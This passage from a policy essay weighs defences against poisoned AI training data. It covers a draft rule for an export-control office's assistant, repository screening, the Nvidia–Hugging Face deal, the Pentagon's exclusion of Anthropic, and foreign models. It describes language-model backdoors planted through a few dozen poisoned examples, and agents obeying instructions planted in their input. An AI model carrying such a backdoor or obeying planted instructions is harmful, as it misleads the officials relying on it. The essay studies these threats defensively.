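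Cost was one reason. The head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November that he was quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee, to prepare for certification, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The Small Business Administration put the cost at up to $600,000. These figures probably overstate the cost of certification itself, because they appear to include security work that contractors should have done already.

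There were also too few assessors. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* cites the Small Business Administration's count of roughly 100 approved assessment organisations for more than 120,000 small businesses, or about 1,200 businesses each. At five assessments a week per organisation, the first round would take more than four and a half years. People who can judge the history of a training set are surely scarcer than people who can inspect a company's passwords and firewalls.

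The government did not always check the assessors properly. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* describes an audit which found that the Pentagon had authorised two organisations that had not signed the code of conduct, and four without confirming that their quality-control leads held the right certificates. Self-assessment has its own weakness. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports surveys suggesting that contractors' confidence has grown faster than their ability to prove they comply.

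The scheme also reached further than it needed to. Officials marked sensitive data so inconsistently that some companies had to secure whole packages of documents when only a small part needed protection. The same witness said the Pentagon's own task force considered clearer marking the best way to reduce the number of companies that bear the cost. A rule on "training data" could also reach too far, because almost any text or picture might become training data. The rule should cover only data that a supplier actually uses in a listed high-consequence system.

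Many contractors still saw value in CMMC. In Redspin's survey, 78.2% of firms already had certification or were still pursuing it, although Redspin earns money from assessments and its respondents may have been unusually keen. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a scheme that relies less on inspecting companies at a single moment, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Hashes suit that aim because a computer can check them every day without an assessor.

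### A draft rule for the export-control office

The office's AI assistant would qualify for a mandatory rule because a wrong "routine" label could let a weapons component leave the country. A short rule for it that takes account of both precedents might read as follows.

1. The office and its suppliers hash all training data and model weights with SHA-256. The office checks the weights it runs every morning.
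2. Suppliers record the source and date of each item of training data, or write "unknown".
3. Two people from different companies label each training document independently, and a third settles disagreements.
4. The assistant saves a dated copy of every web page it uses.
5. The office trains on an officer's decision only if the officer opened the document.
6. Suppliers report suspected tampering within 72 hours, and send a full account within 30 days.
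7. A supplier that knowingly falsifies a record pays for replacing the system. An honest "unknown" carries no penalty, but the office must then reread a random 5% of the documents marked "routine" each day.

If an intruder with a stolen password replaced the model's weights, the office would find out the next morning and have to reread at most one day's "routine" documents. Rereading 1,600 documents at two minutes each would take about 53 hours.

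The rule would also guard against a dishonest labeller. If honest people get 5% of labels wrong, the second labeller would disagree with about 86 of the 90 false labels and some 1,900 honest ones. After the third person had settled the disputes, about nine false labels would remain, far fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor. The dishonest labeller would also stand out, with around 267 disputed labels against an average of 190 for each honest colleague. The second set of labels would take about 670 hours and the disputes another 66, which is reasonable for a system this important but would be excessive for a minor one, such as a system that sorts parking permits.

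The condition on officers' decisions would keep "routine" labels on unread documents out of the next round of training, provided that officers read the documents they opened.

Other attacks would get through. The rule would not flag the trading company's oddly worded applications, because they are genuine and correctly labelled. If someone later became suspicious, the office could use the source records to remove that company's files and retrain. A front company's website would still mislead the assistant on the day it appeared, but staff could use the saved copies to find every summary that had relied on it.

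A backdoor in the base model would also pass, and the supplier would probably have written "unknown" for most of the training data. The office's main protection would then be the daily rereading, which has a 40% chance of catching a ten-document shipment on the day it arrives.

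## Who should be in charge, and what would tighter control cost?

A rule like the one drafted for the export-control office needs a body to enforce it, but every candidate either lacks the legal power or has a stake in the outcome. Tighter control would also burden people who sell nothing to governments, such as the volunteers who maintain public datasets.

### What screening would do to volunteers and small firms

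The case for screening uploads is that an anonymous user who is caught can try again without penalty, as could the user who uploaded the malware that JFrog found on Hugging Face.

The organisations that would do the screening vary widely in size. Volunteers write and correct Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, funded mainly by donations, has several hundred staff, who run the servers and software but don't approve articles. Common Crawl is a non-profit that had only a handful of employees for most of its history. One of its regular crawls can hold more than two billion pages, and a person working non-stop would need over 60 years to spend one second on each.

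Review before publication can work even when volunteers do it. Since 2008, German-language Wikipedia has by default shown most readers the last version of each article that an experienced editor checked for vandalism. A training snapshot limited to checked versions would keep out most last-minute edits, though it would be slightly out of date. Wikipedias in small languages, which Carlini and colleagues found more exposed, may not have enough editors to do this.

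Hugging Face has more money but also far more to check. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the company, counts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on the platform. Spending an hour on each would take about 1,900 people a year. But Erfan and colleagues found only 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and about 54 people could review those in a year at the same rate. They would catch misleading instructions and missing records, but an hour is not enough to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

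Identity checks would be a minor nuisance for a registered company but a serious problem for a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym because her government dislikes her work. The platform would also have to protect the passport scans it collected, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July obtained credentials for its databases. A foreign intelligence service could supply a real person with real papers, so the checks would stop more petty criminals than spies. Applying the checks only to popular uploads would spare most users.

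Liability would do the most damage if it applied regardless of fault. Nobody can prove that a large dataset is clean, so a university's lawyers would probably advise against releasing one, while a big company could buy insurance or pay the damages. Exempting volunteers does leave the loss with the user, as supporters of liability can point out, but a ministry that gets a dataset free can better afford to check it than the people who gave it away. Volunteers could much more easily accept liability for knowingly false statements. Lohn suggested the gentler measure of using federal grants to help projects identify which contributors they can trust.

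### One owner for the main repository

Security rules with high fixed costs favour large firms, and one of the largest may soon own the biggest model repository. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

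There is a real security argument for Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". Nvidia promises to improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, and it already signs the models in its own catalogue. It has also promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips.

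The argument against a law requiring Hugging Face to refuse risky uploads is that Nvidia would be judging its competitors' files. Nvidia is the platform's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Backdoor detectors often raise false alarms, and a competitor would struggle to contest a refusal based on one because few outsiders could repeat the test.

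American antitrust officials are asking similar questions. According to NDTV, the Justice Department wants to know whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers relevant to national security. These inquiries may lead to nothing, but The Next Web (2026) notes that the deal needs approval in several jurisdictions and that objections from competition authorities ended Nvidia's $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022.

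The promises of openness also depend on who runs Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that this raised doubts about the purchase and about Nvidia's commitment to open models. Huang returned on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI" (HotHardware, *It's Official*).

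Regulators could turn the promises into conditions for approving the deal. They could also require the platform to publish its reasons for removing a model and let an outside body hear appeals. Without such conditions, a government that gave repositories new screening duties would give a chipmaker power over its competitors.

### Excluding a supplier

The biggest test in AI so far of the government's power to exclude risky suppliers involved an American company, in a dispute unrelated to poisoned data. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work,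 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The designation relied on two laws, and two courts disagreed about it. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic and called the government's evidence "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the court found "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

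ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But the company builds restrictions into Claude, and they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would change the model to block tasks the department considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

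Excluding suppliers based on what they could do has some appeal for anyone worried about poisoning, because it lets officials act in time. Officials can't reliably inspect a model's weights, so if they had to prove malice first, they might never be able to act.

But nearly every model maker would meet the test, because all of them train their own models and most can update them. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

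Her distinction matters for poisoning because a buyer can read about a disclosed restriction, test it and choose another product, whereas a backdoor is hidden. If suppliers think that disclosing restrictions may get them excluded, they will disclose less, and rules that rely on honest records will work less well. The Pentagon can fairly answer that disclosure doesn't help a commander whose system refuses an order during an operation. That is a reason to end the contract, but the Pentagon can do so without calling the supplier a security risk.

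The case isn't over. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

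Contractors bear much of the cost. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Anthropic's technology. A contractor may not know which model a subcontractor's document-search tool uses. An AI bill of materials would list the model, but few suppliers could provide a complete one.

### Foreign models

Excluding models by country of origin is easier to defend than excluding them over a contract dispute. A model's maker is in the best position to hide a backdoor in it, and Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese company might be unable to refuse a request to plant one. In September 2025, NIST's AI testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted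 in their input. That weakness is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from some jobs, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

The argument against exclusion is that it removes useful tools to avoid a danger nobody has yet demonstrated. Chinese laboratories have released open models that rival leading American ones on benchmarks at a much lower cost, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after its break-in because American ones would not process the logs. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly, according to Mint. Many of these companies profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips to run them, but the point about cost doesn't depend on their motives.

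If an agency has downloaded a Chinese model's weights to its own machine, the D.C. Circuit's concern about updates doesn't apply, but the concern about how the developer trained the model still does.

Lohn's objection to cutting foreigners off is more strategic. US sanctions forced GitHub to restrict access in some countries, and China then began promoting domestic alternatives such as Gitee. If developers elsewhere start downloading from those sites, the sites become another route for tampered resources. Lohn compares this to chip manufacturing, where losing its dominance left the United States less confident that its chips were secure. He wants the United States to stay dominant in sharing platforms, which may not reassure other countries. China would probably have built its own platforms anyway, but sanctions gave its developers a reason to use them.

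An agency could get most of the benefit of excluding foreign models by limiting what it uses them for. It could ban them from decisions like the export-control office's triage, but allow them on an isolated machine for work that staff check, such as sorting the logs of a break-in. The defence act's waivers already allow some exceptions of this kind for DeepSeek.

### Secret warnings and public trust

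If the criterion is knowledge of attackers, intelligence agencies have the best claim to lead. If a spy learned that a foreign service was poisoning a dataset, the NSA would hear about it long before NIST. Much of what the public knows about poisoning also comes from research these agencies funded. Lohn lists the intelligence research agency IARPA and its Pentagon counterpart, DARPA, among the funders of the "poison frogs" and BadNets research. That research was published openly, which shows that secret agencies can sponsor public work.

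But a secret warning can't prompt a recall, so a civilian agency, hospital or foreign ally that uses the same dataset would go on using it. Maintainers might also be unwilling to cooperate. A Wikipedia editor in Brazil, for example, has little reason to do what an American spy agency asks and some reason to suspect its motives.

This kind of suspicion has damaged trust in NIST before. In 2006 it published a standard that included Dual EC, an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose certain values in the method could hold a secret key for predicting its output. After press reports in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this, NIST told people to stop using Dual EC. An agency that publishes a list of "known-good" datasets would need more trust than NIST had in 2013.

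Lohn would divide the work among agencies. NIST or the National Science Foundation would track who makes and uses shared resources, the intelligence agencies would judge what adversaries can and want to do, and Homeland Security might assess the country's exposure to untrustworthy resources. Hershkovitz gives another reason for mixing staff. Security officials talk about assurance and deterrence, engineers talk about benchmarks and statistical performance, and each group misses things the other would notice. He thinks similar misunderstandings were common in the early years of cybersecurity.

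### Poisoning a rival's systems

A government that defends against data poisoning may also want to use it. Corrupting the software that picks targets for an enemy's missiles could save lives, and armies have long tried to deceive each other. An agency responsible for both defence and attack has to decide whether to publish a hidden flaw it finds in a popular model. Publishing the flaw protects everyone, including the adversary, while keeping it secret preserves a weapon but leaves the agency's own country exposed. American agencies already weigh this choice for ordinary software flaws through a formal review, and could do the same for models and datasets.

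Shared resources are a bad place to attack because the attacker can't choose the victims. The Juniper break-in shows another danger, which is that a design that allows one party a secret key can work just as well for another. Juniper's product used a version of Dual EC, and the intruders, whom Lohn describes as Chinese based on public attributions, changed how it generated random numbers so that they could decrypt traffic. Researchers later found that the intruders had needed only to replace one value with their own.

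Lohn proposed in 2021 that the United States start an international dialogue on the ethics of attacking shared machine-learning resources, aimed at declaring some systems off-limits. He would begin with datasets and models for self-driving cars, since sabotaging them mainly endangers civilians. He argued that an agreement might deter some attacks and would help justify an aggressive response to others.

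One objection is that nobody could check compliance. If investigators can't tell whether a model is poisoned, they can't tell which state poisoned it, and a forceful response against the wrong country could be worse than the attack. Civilian resources can also have military uses. A dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars could help train a military vehicle, and a state at war might then regard the dataset as a fair target.

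There is also a discouraging precedent. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of technology supply chains and try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. The agreement didn't prevent the later Russian operations NotPetya and SolarWinds. Supporters of norms can answer that it gave other governments a shared standard by which to condemn them.

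Rivals may see the proposal as self-serving, since Lohn acknowledges that the United States is among the countries with the most to lose. To address this, the United States could unilaterally promise not to poison public datasets or repositories, while reserving the right to attack an enemy's closed military systems. It would give up little, because an attack on a public dataset would also harm American users. Other states might not believe the promise, but it would give American agencies a rule to follow and make an intelligence agency somewhat more credible as a protector of public data.

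### When the government changes its own data

A lead body would need the power to decide which version of a dataset is correct, but governments have their own reasons for changing data. In *Data Manipulation within the US Federal Government* (The Lancet), Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) used archived copies to examine 232 federal health datasets modified in the first months of 2025. They judged that 114 (49%) had changed substantially. In 106 of those, the change replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried any note of the change.

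The government's stated reason was an executive order of 20 January 2025, which declared that federal policy recognises two sexes and required agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender" in official documents. A new administration can set its own terminology, and agencies routinely revise datasets, often to correct mistakes.

The lack of notice is harder to defend. If a survey asked people for their gender and the column is now labeled "sex", the label is wrong for some answers. A medical model trained on that column will learn a few wrong facts, mostly about transgender patients, and its overall accuracy will hardly change. This isn't data poisoning as NIST defines it, since nobody seems to have altered the files to affect an AI system, but it would be just as hard for a developer to notice.

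Hashes would expose an unannounced change only if somebody outside the agency kept the old ones. Keeping an independent list costs little. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all five billion pictures in LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. Keeping copies of the data costs more, but federal health datasets are small compared with picture collections. Freilich and Kesselheim could make their comparison only because somebody had saved the old versions.

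The same risk applies to any power to remove "false" data from public sources. A democratic government could drift towards China's mix of security and censorship if the office that screens for poisoning also decides which claims are true. It would be safer to limit that office to checking where data came from and whether anyone changed it, and to leave disputes about content to others.

### How long to wait

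There is a serious argument for Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk. While the export-control office tests its assistant, officers work through 2,000 documents a day by hand, and they may not reach the page that would have stopped a shipment until it has left. Delay can also push staff towards unapproved chatbots that nobody has tested for the job.

Whether a check is worth the wait depends on what it can find. Suppose waiting costs the office c dollars a month, the check takes t months, a successful attack would cost L dollars, and the check would prevent a share r of such attacks. If p is the chance that somebody has poisoned the system by the route being checked, waiting pays when

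p × r × L > c × t, or p > ct / rL.

Suppose each month of delay costs $50,000 and an attack would cost $10 million. (Both figures are invented, and a missed weapons component could cost far more.) Rechecking the labels might take two weeks and prevent 80% of attacks made through them, so it is worth doing if the chance of such an attack is above about 0.3%. Searching a hosted base model for backdoors might take three months and prevent 5% of attacks made through the model, so it is worth doing only if the chance of such an attack is above 30%.

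The formula supports Hegseth's position on long model tests that find little, and his critics' position on quick checks of files, labels and permissions. The threshold also depends heavily on how a system is used. If an attack could cost $1 billion, the threshold for the three-month search falls to 0.3%. A mistake about the Chinese ship could have cost far more than that, and tracing the claim about its cargo would have taken only a few hours.

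The Pentagon doesn't always put speed first. Earlier in 2026, it began removing Claude from its workflows because it considered the supplier a risk. The removal took time and disrupted contractors' work. The Pentagon could accept shorter delays to check the models it keeps.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares the American bodies that could plausibly lead, along with the largest platform.

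| Body | Power | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Writes standards but can't enforce them | Strong on measurement; it ran the TrojAI tests | Its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American technology abroad |
| CISA | Can order civilian agencies to act, but not the Pentagon or most companies | Strong on software flaws and warnings, weaker on training data | Few commercial interests, but its leaders answer to the White House |
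| NSA | Sets security rules for classified and military systems | Best information about foreign attackers | May want to exploit a flaw instead of disclosing it |
| Pentagon | Can set contract terms and exclude suppliers | Large user with its own testers | Wants fast adoption and has disputes with suppliers |
| GSA | Sets terms for many civilian purchases | Knows contracts better than machine learning | Wants low prices and a wide choice of products |
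| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Can examine agencies' records but can't give orders | Strong on audits; would need more AI specialists | Independent of the agencies it audits, though it answers to Congress |
| Hugging Face | Can remove an upload immediately | Knows its own platform best | Would belong to a company that competes with its users |

NIST is the best choice to write the standards. It can't enforce them, but that also makes it less threatening to volunteers and foreign maintainers, and agencies can enforce the standards through their purchasing contracts. CISA could receive reports of poisoning and issue recalls. The NSA could be required to share what it learns about a public resource within a fixed time unless a senior official signs a delay. The Government Accountability Office could hold the independent hashes and check whether agencies had changed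 data without saying so.

Dividing the work this way slows it down, and agencies may need to withdraw a poisoned model within hours. CISA can already issue emergency directives to civilian agencies, so it could order them to stop using the model that day. It couldn't give that order to the Pentagon, where a wrong answer from the model might do the most harm.
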